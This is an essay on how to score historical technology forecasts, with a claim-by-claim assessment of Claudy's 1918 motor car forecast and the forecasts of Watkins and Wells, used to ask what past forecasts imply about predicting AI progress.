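# Historical technology forecasts and what they teach about predicting AI progress

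## What a technology forecast claims and how it is scored

A technology forecast is a statement about what a technology will do, look like, cost or cause at a later time. Engineers, magazines, military committees and novelists have made such forecasts for more than a century, and people now cite the old ones in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). People who doubt that AI will soon transform the economy cite failed predictions of widespread flying cars, while people who expect the transformation cite a forecaster who was ridiculed at the time but turned out to be right. When does the success or failure of a past forecast support a conclusion about AI?

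Examples alone can't show whether long-range forecasting works, because both sides can find them. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) noted that writers who believe in it list a few prescient cases, while those who doubt it list a few embarrassing ones. The economist Tyler Cowen has asked how good past thinkers were at predicting the future, and warned against looking only at those who became famous for getting something big right. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, quotes the remark as a common reason for doubting forecasts about AI. An old forecast is usable evidence only if we can establish what it claimed, whether the claim came true and how surprising it was at the time. The forecasts we examine must also be a fair sample of all the forecasts people made, and resemble the AI forecast in the respect that matters.

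Technology forecasting became an organised activity after the Second World War. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) traces the modern practice to *Toward New Horizons*, a 1945 report in which a committee under Theodore von Kármán told the U.S. Army Air Forces what wartime technology implied for future research. The RAND Corporation, which began in the late 1940s as an adviser to the Air Force, later developed the Delphi method. In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, read a summary of one another's answers and revise their own, usually over several rounds. Private companies took up technology forecasting in earnest in the 1960s and 1970s.

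### Five things a forecast can get right or wrong

The National Research Council's definition of technology forecasting covers a technology's invention, timing, characteristics, performance and rate of diffusion, meaning how fast it spreads among possible users after it first works. The definition leaves out the consequences of the technology's use, which readers often care about most. Including consequences, a forecast can be right or wrong about five things: feasibility, form, date, adoption and consequences.

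An invented example shows how a forecast can be right about one thing and wrong about others. Suppose a magazine wrote in 1960: "By 1980 a machine running on rails will wash the windows of most office towers, and the window cleaner's trade will disappear." Suppose the first such machine went on sale in 1995 and used suction to hold on to the glass instead of rails. By 2010 most towers had one. The number of window cleaners stayed the same, because owners now wanted their windows washed four times as often and needed people to tend the machines.

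| Part of the forecast | Claim made in 1960 | Invented outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: can anyone build it? | A machine can wash the windows | It can | Right |
| Form: what shape does it take? | It runs on rails | It clings by suction | Wrong |
| Date: when does it arrive? | By 1980 | 1995 | Wrong by 15 years |
| Adoption: how widely do people use it? | Most office towers | Most office towers, by 2010 | Right in extent, 30 years late |
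| Consequences: what follows from its use? | The trade disappears | The trade survives | Wrong |

A strict judge treats the magazine's sentence as a single claim and marks it false. A judge who scores its five claims separately, and allows for late adoption, marks two of them true. A generous judge asks only whether machines came to wash the windows of office towers, and marks the sentence true. The sentence can therefore score 0%, 40% or 100% without any judge making a mistake. Real forecasts also combine claims that turn out very differently, as *Scientific American*'s January 1918 article on the motor car did.

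Separating the parts of a forecast also limits what an old failure can prove. The window machine is a fair reason to distrust the date on a forecast, but it is not evidence that forecasters misjudge what engineers can build. The forum post *Futurism’s Track Record* gives the impression, without a count to support it, that past futurists judged feasibility far better than they judged dates, social consequences or which products would sell. If that is even roughly true, averaging over all five parts hides the most useful information in the record.

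### Hit rates and base rates

The simplest score is the hit rate, the share of forecasts that a judge marks correct, but it can badly mislead. In March 1884 Sergeant John Finley began issuing tornado forecasts twice a day for eighteen regions of the United States. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, reports that 2,708 of 2,803 forecasts were correct, or 96.6%. A critic pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%.

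The critic was right that always answering "no tornado" gives a better hit rate, but that never warns anyone, and Finley's forecasts did show some skill. Tornadoes occurred in 51 of the 2,803 cases, or 1.8%. That figure is the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened and is used as a starting estimate. When Finley forecast a tornado, one followed 28 times out of 100, about fifteen times the base rate.

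Meteorologists therefore separate accuracy from skill. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an international group of weather researchers, defines skill as accuracy relative to some unskilled reference forecast. It gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is accurate but has little value. The group also uses "hit rate" in another sense, for the share of actual events that were forecast. Finley's hit rate in this sense would be 28 out of 51.

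A 50% hit rate for technology forecasts means little unless we know how likely the forecasts were to come true. For example, three people might each make twenty forecasts and get ten right. Anna forecast inventions of a kind that arrives on time in one case out of twenty. Guessing would have got her about one hit, so she did far better than chance. Ben answered yes-or-no questions with even odds, so he did no better than a coin toss. Carl forecast that certain long-established trends would continue, as such trends do nineteen times out of twenty. He should have got about nineteen right, so ten is a poor result.

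Old technology forecasts usually lack a baseline for comparison. Muehlhauser suggests two: a poll of broadly educated people taken when the experts made their forecast, or a straight-line continuation of whatever trend the data then showed. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran forecasting tournaments on political and economic events, built a baseline into his questions by giving experts fixed sets of answers, for example that a state's borders would expand, contract or stay the same. Random guessing would get that question right a third of the time, so experts can be scored against that rate. Long-range technology forecasts are seldom stated in a form that allows this.

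One difficulty with base rates is choosing the reference class, the group of past cases to which a forecaster compares the new one. Somebody judging the window machine in 1960 could have compared it with all machines that inventors proposed as replacements for a manual trade, or only with those that a manufacturer had already shown working. The second group presumably had a higher success rate. A forecaster who already favours a conclusion can choose the class that supports it.

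The National Research Council describes a procedure, proposed by forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, that makes it harder to pick analogies to support a preferred forecast. An administrator first defines the target situation, with advice from experts who are unbiased or whose biases oppose one another. The administrator then recruits at least five experts, who list as many analogies as they can before considering how close each one is. They then rate each analogy's similarity to the target and match its outcome to a possible outcome of the target. A rule fixed beforehand, such as "adopt the outcome of the analogy with the highest rating", turns the ratings into a forecast. The procedure limits the choice of analogy but doesn't make it objective, since the experts still decide what counts as similar.

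### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecast that gives a probability is much better suited to scoring than one that says only that something will happen. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Kolassa's *The Brier score and its decomposition* uses a made-up set of 64 forecasts as an example. Of the 12 events the forecaster gave a 75% chance, 9 happened, which is perfect calibration. The forecaster was too sure at the extremes, where 2 of the 8 "impossible" events happened and 1 of the 8 "certain" ones did not.

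Good calibration is easy to achieve if the questions are easy. Muehlhauser's example is a person who always gives a fair coin a 50% chance of coming up heads and so stays well calibrated. A useful score has to reward forecasters for moving away from 50% when they have grounds to, and penalise them for doing so when they don't.

The Brier score does this. It is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with an outcome coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

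Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Here N is the number of forecasts and Σ means the sum over all of them. Lower is better, zero is perfect, and a person who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Suppose a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 90%, 60% and 20%, and the first two happen:

- 90%, happened: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- 60%, happened: (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16
- 20%, did not happen: (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04

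The score is (0.01 + 0.16 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.07, which is very good. If the third event had also happened, its term would have been 0.64 and the score would have been 0.27, slightly worse than answering 50% throughout. A Brier score from only a handful of forecasts deserves little weight because a single outcome can change it this much.

Brier (1950) introduced the score at the U.S. Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, because he wanted a measure that forecasters could not game. His version adds the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives double the figures used here. In his example, it rained on 3 occasions out of 10. A forecaster who cannot tell one occasion from another does best by stating the base rate, 30%, every time, which scores 0.21 on the scale from 0 to 1. Forecasting "no rain" all ten times scores 0.30,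 even though it is right seven times. The actual forecasts in his table scored about 0.1, so they contained information beyond the base rate.

Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. A forecaster who correctly believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 if she says so, 0.25 if she exaggerates to 90%, and 0.30 if she claims certainty, where lower is better. Kolassa notes that using the plain gaps without squaring them would reverse the incentive, because she could then expect 0.42 for her honest 70% and only 0.30 for claiming certainty.

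How to read a 50% hit rate also depends on the forecaster's stated confidence. Someone who gives every forecast a 50% chance and gets half of them right is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.25. If they had given every forecast a 90% chance, their score would be a worse 0.41, and their next "90%" shouldn't be taken at face value. However, the Brier score doesn't adjust for difficulty. It is easier to score well on events that always or never happen than on events that happen half the time. Muehlhauser therefore warns against ranking people who forecast different things, because those who forecast sports or weather may score better than those who forecast rare disasters simply because they have more data.

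### Why old forecasts resist scoring

Hardly any historical technology forecasts came with a probability, so the best scoring methods can't be used on them. Muehlhauser found that long-range forecasting exercises often give no indication of confidence, and that the rest mostly use words such as "possibly" and "likely", which can stand for very different probabilities. A missing date is worse, because the forecast can then never fail. If someone predicts that people will "one day" live under the sea, a defender of the forecast can always ask for more time.

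Vague wording can make a forecast hard to score even when it has a date. A 1977 forecast that the average American car would get 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 is easy to judge. A 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991 is harder. Muehlhauser observes that computer networks grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the decade in which the forecast came true depends on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of users. Another 1964 forecast was that there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear whether a chess program would count, or a machine that could pass an IQ test and do nothing else.

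*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) says that a forecast's target has to be well specified and possible to check unambiguously. It adds that the most common target of earlier AI forecasts, a general notion of human-level machine intelligence, had no metric. Chess has one, a rating scale that includes both programs and people.

Even a precisely worded forecast can be hard to score. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million. Researchers who tried to check it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted from age 15. Often nobody had planned to check the forecasts at all. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, no one connected with the best-known long-range studies ever checked how their forecasts had turned out, and forecasters who don't expect to be checked have little reason to be careful.

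The forecasts we remember are not a fair sample of those made, and the resulting distortion is called a selection effect. People quote striking successes and comic failures but forget dull forecasts that were roughly right. In the discussion under *Futurism's Track Record*, one reader credits Murray Leinster's 1946 story "A Logic Named Joe" with predicting networked home computers and something like a search engine. Another replies that pulp magazines printed so much varied science fiction that a searcher could find a plausible match for almost any later invention. Leinster may not have been merely lucky, but because his story was found by looking backwards from the internet, we cannot use it to estimate how often such stories come true.

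Careful scoring also introduces a selection effect. The textbook section *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments* notes that many old forecasts are too ambiguous to judge, and a scorer has little choice but to drop them. The remaining forecasts are more precise, but the people who made them may have been better or worse forecasters than the rest. A list of forecasts also omits developments that nobody foresaw, so a collection that never mentioned antibiotics would still have a hit rate of 100% if every forecast in it came true.

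The last difficulty is that the scorer knows how things turned out. People tend to see past events as more predictable than they were, which psychologists call hindsight bias. This bias leads scorers to read a specific meaning into a vague forecast. For example, a reader who grew up with it immediately recognizes the internet in the "central data storage facility" of a 1964 forecast. The bias also leads scorers to underestimate how hard a forecast was to make, because a bold forecast looks obvious once everyone owns the product. A poll from the year of the forecast would show how likely the event seemed then, but nobody took one for most old forecasts.

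## The 1918 forecast of the motor car, claim by claim

In January 1918, *The Motor Car of the Future* (C. H. Claudy, 1918) predicted a weather-tight, glass-sided car that the driver would steer with one finger. The article makes about a dozen claims, which varied widely in accuracy. Nobody polled American motorists that month about the cars of the future, but advertisements and output figures from the period can partly substitute for a poll and let us judge the forecast in some detail.

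Scientific American published the forecast on 5 January, at the front of its yearly motor issue. A dealer's listing, Rare Newspapers' *Great automobile & truck issue including a car of the future*, gives the picture's caption as "The motorist's dream; a car that is controlled by a set of push buttons." The issue also carried features on tyres, roads and winter radiators, and a separate look ahead by John R. Eustis (Scientific American, 1918). Claudy, a professional magazine writer, began with the disclaimer that "no one really knows anything about the future," which Scientific American's *Imagining the Sleek Car of the Future—in 1918* reprinted a century later.

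The Washington Times ran a version of the article the next day under the headline "Automobile of Tomorrow Will Be Constructed Like a Moving Drawing Room", according to an account by Claudia Geib quoted in Mind Matters' *What Goes Right and Wrong When We Predict a High-Tech Future*. The Oakland Tribune followed on 10 March with an illustration. Gizmodo's *Motor Car of the Future (1918)* lists its features, including a car without clutch or gears. Sounddragon (2016), *The car of the future (1918)*, is a forum post of the text that goes with the Washington Times headline. Its wording matches the magazine's own extracts where the two overlap, so it is a usable source for the claims that the magazine has not reprinted.

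### The argument from the engine

Claudy reasoned from the tasks that engines had already taken over. On the first automobiles, he wrote, the engine only pulled the car. A man had to start the engine, stop the car, pump the petrol, turn down the oiler, pump up the tyres, and fill and light the oil lamps. By 1918 the engine started itself, powered the lights, and pumped the oil, the petrol and the air for the tyres. Claudy expected braking to come next, and felt himself on "solid ground" because two kinds of power brake were already on the market, one that used engine suction and one that used battery current to wind a cable. He then asked why an engine that could start, light, pump and stop shouldn't also steer.

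Claudy predicted that the driver would hold a small control board in his lap, connected to the car by a flexible electric cable. One finger lever would steer, another would change speed, and buttons would work the lights, heating, horn and brakes. Because the board was movable, the driver could sit on the left, on the right or, on country roads, even on the back seat. For readers who might doubt that a cable could carry so many signals, Claudy pointed to the church organ of the time, which had five keyboards and hundreds of stops and sent all their signals through one flexible cable.

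By the question about steering, Claudy meant that the engine would supply the force while a person still decided, moment by moment, where to go. Driving would become "a mental, not physical exercise". A modern reader could easily mistake the question for a forecast of self-driving cars, which other people made later.

The argument wrongly treats all the driver's tasks as alike. Cranking an engine and pumping oil were pure chores, so drivers lost nothing when the car took them over. Turning a steering wheel also took effort, but it was how the driver chose where the car went. Claudy had noticed that cars were demanding less effort from drivers, and that trend did continue, with power brakes and power steering now standard. But the trend gave no reason to expect that drivers would want a new way to direct the car. Power steering even removed much of the reason to replace the wheel, because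 it made the wheel easy to turn.

The organ comparison supports the claim that lever steering is feasible, and Claudy was right about that. Some drivers with disabilities steer by joystick. But a cable failure is more dangerous in a car than in an organ, because the car can leave the road. The newspaper version of the article also described a push-button garage door with a release lever, so that the owner could work the door by hand if the power went off. A steering lever on a cable would have needed a backup at least as good, and a wheel on a mechanical column already worked without power.

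Claudy believed that the means of control were "undergoing a revolution right now". A year earlier, in January 1917, *New $500 Cars Rarely Fail*, also in Scientific American, had observed that most cars, whether they cost $500 or $5,000, now shared the same essential principles. That remark concerned engines and chassis more than controls, so it doesn't refute him. But it describes an industry that was settling on a standard design, and a control that millions of people have learned to use is harder to replace than a hand pump.

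### The claims scored

The table separates the form each thing took from the date it arrived. The verdicts on form are judgements, and a reasonable person could rate several of them one step higher or lower.

| Claim | Date Claudy gave | What happened | Form | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather-tight body | None | Closed cars made up 90% of open and closed passenger cars built in 1929 | Right | Nothing to judge |
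| Glass sides, front, rear and roof | None | Windows all round, but in a steel body and usually under a steel roof | Partly right | Nothing to judge |
| Power plant at the rear axle | "Not-too-near future" | Most petrol cars kept the engine in front; many electric cars have a motor at the rear | Partly right | Too vague |
| Fuel turned directly into electricity | "One day" | Fuel cells do this, usually with hydrogen, in very few cars | Partly right | Cannot fail |
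| Power brakes | Next in line | Now standard | Right | Too vague |
| Foot brakes gone, except on cheap cars | "In two or three years" | Cars still have a brake pedal | Wrong | Wrong |
| Finger lever instead of a steering wheel | None | Cars still have a wheel | Wrong | Has not arrived in 108 years |
| Movable seats and no driver's seat | None | Front seats adjust, but the driver has a fixed place | Wrong | Nothing to judge |
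| Puncture-proof tyres and no spare | None | Ordinary tyres still puncture; many new cars carry no spare | Wrong | Nothing to judge |
| Six-inch clearance, because bad roads will vanish | None | Cars became low; bad roads remain | Partly right | Nothing to judge |
| Push-button garage doors | Already patented | Now common | Not a forecast | Nothing to judge |

Claudy made ten forecasts, not counting the garage door, which had already been invented. Two are right, four are partly right and four are wrong. He scores 20% if only the right forecasts count, 40% if the partly right ones get half marks, and 60% if they get full marks. The two right forecasts, the weather-tight body and the power brake, describe things that buyers could already get in January 1918. Claudy did well when he predicted that an existing product would become widespread, and mostly badly when he predicted a new arrangement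 of the car's parts.

He gave a near date only once. Scientific American's *The Future*, a collection of old predictions from the magazine's archive, reprints his statement that "in two or three years" foot brakes would be "things of the past except on cheap cars", which meant by 1920 or 1921. Cars still have brake pedals today. In late 1923, carmakers were still arguing about which wheels to put brakes on. Time's *Business & Finance* reported that Buick had adopted four-wheel brakes for its 1924 models and that Studebaker was advertising front-wheel braking as dangerous.

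At least two later versions of the article omit this failed prediction: the newspaper text that Sounddragon posted, and the extract that Scientific American printed a hundred years on, which includes the weather-tight body and the finger lever. A person who read only one of these would think that Claudy had set no deadlines. The omission may not have been meant to mislead, since an editor who wanted a lively paragraph would have had reason to cut a remark about foot brakes. Even so, it shows that the selection effect can operate within a single article as well as between forecasts.

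Some of Claudy's other claims are hard to fault because he hedged them. He put the power plant near the rear axle, then conceded that engineers probably couldn't do this with a petrol engine, and said he wouldn't quarrel over the kind of engine or where it sat. Others had the same idea that year. The Detroit Historical Society holds a drawing, signed by James Scripps Booth in October 1918, of a rear-engine car with a flexible shaft running the car's length to drive the radiator fan at the front.

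Cooling was still a problem in the late 1930s, when H. Crane listed it among the obstacles to rear engines, along with space, weight distribution, directional stability and cost. Crane had set out his own expectations in *The Future Passenger Car* at about the time of Claudy's article. In October 1945 Scientific American's *Motor Cars Tomorrow* still called rear-engine vehicles "possibilities". The Volkswagen Beetle and a few other successful cars used the layout. Today's electric cars come closer to what Claudy wanted, although he noted that the electric cars of 1918 already had their motors near the driven wheels.

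His forecast for tyres could come true in three ways. A puncture-proof tyre would probably arrive, somebody would make a substitute for rubber, and if neither happened, somebody would find a substitute for air. Chemists did produce synthetic rubber, but most car tyres still hold air and a nail can still puncture them. Many new cars carry no spare, as he predicted, but their makers usually supply a repair kit instead, or tyres that can run flat for a while.

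Claudy was right that cars would be low, but his reason was doubtful. He thought good roads would make it possible for people to step into cars instead of climbing up to them, as they now do. By the late 1930s, Crane was complaining that low seats, which makers had adopted to make cars look streamlined, interfered with safety and vision. Fashion was therefore part of the cause. Better roads presumably helped too, but Claudy had said there would be no bad roads in the future.

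### From one car in ten to nine in ten

The claim about the weather-tight body has the best data. *The Output of Individual Manufacturing Industries* (Fabricant, 1940) tabulates American production from census returns and counts open and closed passenger cars separately. The shares below exclude trucks, taxis, buses and all other types.

| Year | Open cars (thousands) | Closed cars (thousands) | Closed share |
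|---|---|---|---|
| 1919 | 1,400 | 157 | 10% |
| 1923 | 2,215 | 1,202 | 35% |
| 1929 | 444 | 3,917 | 90% |
| 1937 | 20 | 3,826 | 99% |

In the four years to 1923, production of open cars rose to its peak while their share of the market fell from 90% to 65%. A manufacturer who watched only his own output of open cars would have seen the growth but not the falling share. By 1929, production had fallen by four-fifths.

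Somebody forecasting the 1929 figure in 1923 could have started from public data. Time gave the closed share of the industry's output as 10% in 1919 and 35% at the time of writing. The forecaster would also have needed a rule for extrapolating from those figures. Forecasters often use a logistic curve for the spread of a new product. This S-shaped curve climbs slowly at first, is steepest when half the market has switched, and flattens as it approaches a ceiling. If the ceiling is 100%, the number of closed cars for each open car grows by the same factor every year, which makes the curve easy to work with.

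- In 1919 there were 157 / 1,400 = 0.112 closed cars for each open one.
- In 1923 there were 1,202 / 2,215 = 0.543.
- The ratio grew by a factor of 0.543 / 0.112 = 4.84 in four years, which is about 1.483 a year.
- Six more years at that rate give 0.543 × 1.483⁶ = 5.78 closed cars for each open one in 1929.
- The closed share is then 5.78 / (1 + 5.78), or 85%.

After six years, in 1929, the logistic curve gives 85%, five percentage points below the actual figure of 90%. A straight line through the same two points gives 73% for 1929 and an impossible 123% for 1937. The logistic curve gives 99% for 1937, which matches the actual figure.

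Yearly figures allow a closer check. *Another Auto History Legend* (2017), by the historian John Heitmann, reprints a series for 1919 to 1927 from John Gunnell's book on convertibles. The comparison below takes the actual shares up to 1927 from that series and the last two from Fabricant. It omits 1926 because the series has a misprint that year, with open and closed cars adding up to 110%.

| Year | Closed share on the logistic curve | Actual closed share |
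|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 20% | 22% |
| 1924 | 45% | 43% |
| 1925 | 54% | 56% |
| 1927 | 72% | 85% |
| 1929 | 85% | 90% |
| 1937 | 99% | 99% |

The curve has closed cars overtaking open ones in the middle of 1924, and in Gunnell's series they did so between 1924 and 1925. Buyers then switched faster than the curve implies, and by 1927 it was 13 points too low. That error would have lost money for a business that relied on the 1927 figure, such as a maker of canvas tops.

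The calculation also assumes that nearly everyone would eventually buy a closed car, which is easy to assume now that we know the outcome. A forecaster in 1923 might have thought that two buyers in five would always prefer open cars. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 60%, drawn through the same two points, gives 58% for 1929 instead of 85%. Both curves fit the 1919 and 1923 figures perfectly, so the forecaster has to choose the ceiling by thinking about why people buy closed cars. One example also can't show how reliable such curves are, because that requires tests on many technologies.

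Claudy had much less evidence in January 1918. According to Fabricant, closed cars began to increase notably only in 1919. A newspaper article from about 1922, *Closed Autos Now Numerous*, puts their share at 1% in 1916 and says that manufacturers made only 71,000 in 1918. A trend line from those years would have shown little sign of the growth that followed. To that extent, Claudy's judgement was better than extrapolating the trend, which would have worked five years later.

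### Why closed bodies spread

According to *Closed Autos Now Numerous*, closed cars had once been rare on the street because makers could not produce them in volume, which kept the price high and demand small. In an advertisement in the Harrisburg Telegraph of 26 January 1918, a Dodge sedan or coupe cost $1,350 and the open touring car about $885, so a permanent roof added roughly half to the price.

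Several changes in manufacturing then came at about the same time. In *Cars as Homes* (2014), Heitmann lists better sheet steel, new ways of making plate glass, advances in welding, sound-deadening materials and the single-unit body, and credits the Budd Manufacturing Company with pioneering many of them. Hudson began to mass-produce a closed car in 1921. By 1926 Budd claimed in its advertisements that cars with its all-steel body cost no more than cars without it. Budd was selling those bodies, but judging by output figures for the following years, price was probably no longer much of an obstacle. Heitmann cites another historian, James J. Flink, who called the closed steel body "the single most significant automotive innovation".

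Buyers chose closed cars mainly because of winter. Around 1920 many owners still stored their cars for the cold months. *Closed Autos Now Numerous* reported that two years later people needed their cars all year and tyre makers had begun to see steady winter demand. Time says carmakers created the closed car to encourage winter driving and keep their factories busy. State officials were increasingly keeping the main highways open through the winter, which made a closed car more useful, and more winter drivers presumably gave officials more reason to clear the roads. Time's other explanations were comfort in bad weather, cleanliness, looks and economy in the long run.

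Early closed cars kept out the rain but did little about the cold. Claudy had promised a button that would warm the car. *Cars as Homes* recounts that independent suppliers started selling hot-water heaters around 1925, but that no system properly mixed heated and fresh air until Nash introduced one in 1937. The heating forecast was right, but good heating took almost twenty years to arrive, even though the closed body that made heating worthwhile had spread through most of the market in ten.

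Claudy correctly predicted the closed car but was wrong about its material. He thought that the body would probably be all glass, and that the frame might go too if anyone discovered malleable glass. Instead, cheap pressed steel made the closed car possible, and glass filled the openings. Mind Matters suggests that forecasters of glass cars overlooked practical matters such as what happens to the glass in a minor collision. Fabricant's comparison of the 1925 and 1935 models of one leading make gives this some support. Safety glass was standard on the later car, but buyers of the earlier one had to pay extra for it. An all-glass car built to Claudy's description in the early 1920s would probably have used ordinary glass.

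### How surprising the forecast was in 1918

The Dodge advertisement appeared three weeks after Claudy's article and offered a sedan that "adjusts itself to all seasons and all weathers". The weather-tight car the article predicted was on sale in Harrisburg that month for $1,350. Crane wrote at about the same time that enclosed cars were already available in practically every grade and that open cars were less in demand.

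Historians have sometimes made the forecast look bolder than it was. Heitmann's book said that the few closed cars built before the First World War were extremely expensive and made by custom coachbuilders. He later found a 1917 magazine advertisement that contradicted this, and published a correction in *Another Auto History Legend*. Dodge dealers already sold closed cars at a premium of about 50%, and Claudy predicted that these would become the normal choice. Someone who relied on the book would have thought he was predicting that a luxury for the rich would become ordinary.

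The idea wasn't new to his readers either. In 1913 Scientific American had published Walter Baunard's "The Future Car", a completely enclosed design that he described as "dust-proof, silent, and comfortable". Gizmodo's *Future Car of 1913 Predicts Future Car of 1933* likens it to the streamlined Dymaxion car that Buckminster Fuller designed two decades later. In a 1917 article, Claudy himself mentioned "the enclosed glass top of the pleasure car" as something his readers would recognise.

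Claudy still deserves some credit for predicting that closed cars would be widely adopted. They were on sale in 1918, but very few people bought them, and a sensible person could have expected them to remain a luxury. But a well-informed motorist might have put the chance that most new cars would be closed by 1930 at anywhere from a third to two-thirds, in which case one correct prediction is weak evidence of skill.

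It is weaker still beside Claudy's 1917 article in the magazine Illustrated World. Few people now quote that article, but Flying Cars and Food Pills' *Dawn of the Flying Car* reprints long passages from it. Claudy forecast the "aeroautocraft", a machine that would drive on roads, cross lakes and fly over hills. He insisted that it was "the logical development of present day tendencies", not a dream, and argued for it much as he would later argue for the finger lever. He wrote that the telegraph, the telephone and the electric light had all grown from feeble beginnings. The car, the motor boat and the aeroplane already existed, and the flying boat combined two of them, so he reasoned that a machine combining all three had to follow.

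Claudy predicted that city streets would be used only for take-off and landing, so congestion would disappear. Separate levels in the air, with the fastest traffic at the top, would replace speed limits, and only faulty construction would cause accidents. Because the craft had to be very light, he gave it an electric engine that would carry no fuel and would draw its power from a wireless source that nobody had yet invented.

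## Other forecasts of transport and household technology, 1900 to 1970

Claudy expected far too much of flying machines in his 1917 article on the "aeroautocraft", which came out a few months before his forecast of the motor car. Between 1900 and 1903, the journalist John Elfreth Watkins, the novelist H. G. Wells and the astronomer Simon Newcomb had greatly underestimated them, each writing that aircraft would not become a serious way to carry passengers or goods. Watkins and Wells did much better on other subjects, so anyone who judged them only by their views on flight would badly underrate them.

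### Watkins's list for the year 2000

Ladies' Home Journal published Watkins's list in December 1900. He wrote that he had asked the "most learned and conservative minds in America" what would happen in their own fields within a century, and had transcribed their answers. He named none of them, so we can't tell which forecasts came from specialists. Open Culture's *In 1900, Ladies’ Home Journal Publishes 28 Predictions for the Year 2000* (2013) calls Watkins a civil engineer. The French journal Futuribles describes him as a journalist of about thirty in the introduction to its reprint of his *The Next One Hundred Years (1900-2000)*.

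He forecast that cars would cost less than horses did in 1900, and that a horse in harness would be as rare as a yoked ox. The United States then had only about 8,000 cars. He was clearly right about the horse in harness, but less clearly right about the price. The Saturday Evening Post estimated that a work horse cost $225 to $250 in 1900, or about $6,400 after inflation, just enough to buy the cheapest imported new car. A used car would easily have cost less than the horse.

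Watkins also expected ordinary trains to run at 120 miles an hour and expresses at 150. Some trains in Europe and Asia now go faster than that. In the United States, Amtrak's Acela began running in December 2000, three weeks before his deadline, and reached 150 on a short part of its route. He also predicted that an express would go from New York to San Francisco in a day and a night, but the journey still takes about three days. Americans had largely given up long-distance trains for cars and aircraft, and Watkins got the trains wrong partly because he had ruled out competition from the air.

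Watkins correctly forecast electric stoves, coffee grinders, dishwashers and dish dryers, but he expected them in central "laboratories" that would cook for whole districts, and he thought buying one's own food would become an extravagance. He also expected central plants to supply city houses with heated and cooled air, "in the same way as now our gas or electricity is furnished." Manufacturers instead made the machines small and cheap enough for each household to own. His communications forecasts were more accurate. He predicted telephone calls from the middle of the Atlantic to Chicago, connections made without an operator, and colour photographs of a battle in China reaching newspapers within an hour.

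The whole list is difficult to score because each numbered item combines several loosely related ideas, as Long Now Foundation's *100 year old predictions from 1900* points out. Editing has made it harder. Watkins wrote that cooked meals would travel to homes "in pneumatic tubes or automobile wagons." The Saturday Evening Post replaced the wagons with an ellipsis and listed the sentence among his failures, although vans and cars now deliver many meals. It also shortened his "liquid-air refrigerators" to "refrigerators", which removed a wrong detail from a forecast that it counted as correct. It claimed that all his predictions were improvements in American life, but the original list includes guns that destroy whole cities.

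The list is also a poor sample of forecasts from 1900. The World Future Society, an association of people interested in forecasting, revived it in 1982, presumably because parts of it looked impressive by then.

### Wells on roads, railways and cities

Wells (1902) gave reasons for his forecasts in *Anticipations*, a set of essays first published in 1901, so we can see where the forecasts went wrong. He thought motor trucks, motor buses and private cars capable of 300 miles a day were "fairly safe prophesying". More boldly, he predicted that motor traffic would get its own wide roads, with separate carriageways for the two directions and bridges instead of level crossings. He thought they would probably be surfaced with good asphalt or, more likely, some quite new substance. Apart from the new substance, this describes a motorway well.

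Wells was less accurate about who would build these roads and when. He expected bus companies to build them privately, to escape slow horse traffic. He also imagined an Englishman of 1910 reading about thousands of miles of them in America and Germany. Governments built most such roads, and Germany began opening its autobahns only in the 1930s. Wells was right that nearly all the railways would survive for decades beside the new roads and keep heavy freight such as coal.

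He expected moving platforms to replace underground trains in city centres within thirty or forty years. Seven parallel platforms would fit in a 24-foot tunnel, each moving four miles an hour faster than the one beside it, so a passenger could step from one to the next until he was travelling at 28 miles an hour. Such platforms had already worked at the Paris Exhibition. Airports and some stations now have slow moving walkways, but no city has replaced its underground railway with them.

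Wells's best reasoning is in the chapter on cities. He admitted that he had once forecast London's growth by assuming that its population, which had multiplied by seven in a century, would do so again. He gave up this method and asked what limited a city's size. He thought people would travel at most an hour each way to work, so the radius of a city depended on how far they could get in an hour.

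- On foot, the radius is about 4 miles and the area π × 4², or roughly 50 square miles.
- At 30 miles an hour, the radius is 30 miles and the area π × 30², or roughly 2,800 square miles.

Wells expected faster transport to spread people out instead of packing them more tightly. Suburbs did spread this way in the twentieth century, and a forecaster who extrapolated the crowding of the nineteenth would have missed it. But Wells took the argument too far. He expected a London citizen of 2000 to be able to live almost anywhere south of Nottingham and east of Exeter, which would require door-to-door speeds of about 100 miles an hour. He also thought it "fairly safe to assume" that Berlin's population would go well over twenty million, and it has never come close.

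In a footnote to the transport chapter, Wells wrote that flying would probably never seriously change transport. In the chapter on war, he predicted a successful aeroplane "very probably before 1950". The Wright brothers flew in December 1903, so his forecast counts as correct, but he had allowed 48 years for something that took about two. Checking only whether something happened by the predicted date hides this kind of pessimism.

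In Anticipations (1901), H. G. Wells foresaw that the side controlling the air could see the enemy, bomb his supplies and frighten his civilians, but he pictured winged balloons ramming each other with steel prows. He could not imagine a submarine "doing anything but suffocate its crew and founder at sea." Within fifteen years, German submarines were sinking British ships in large numbers.

### The designers of 1942 and the private aircraft

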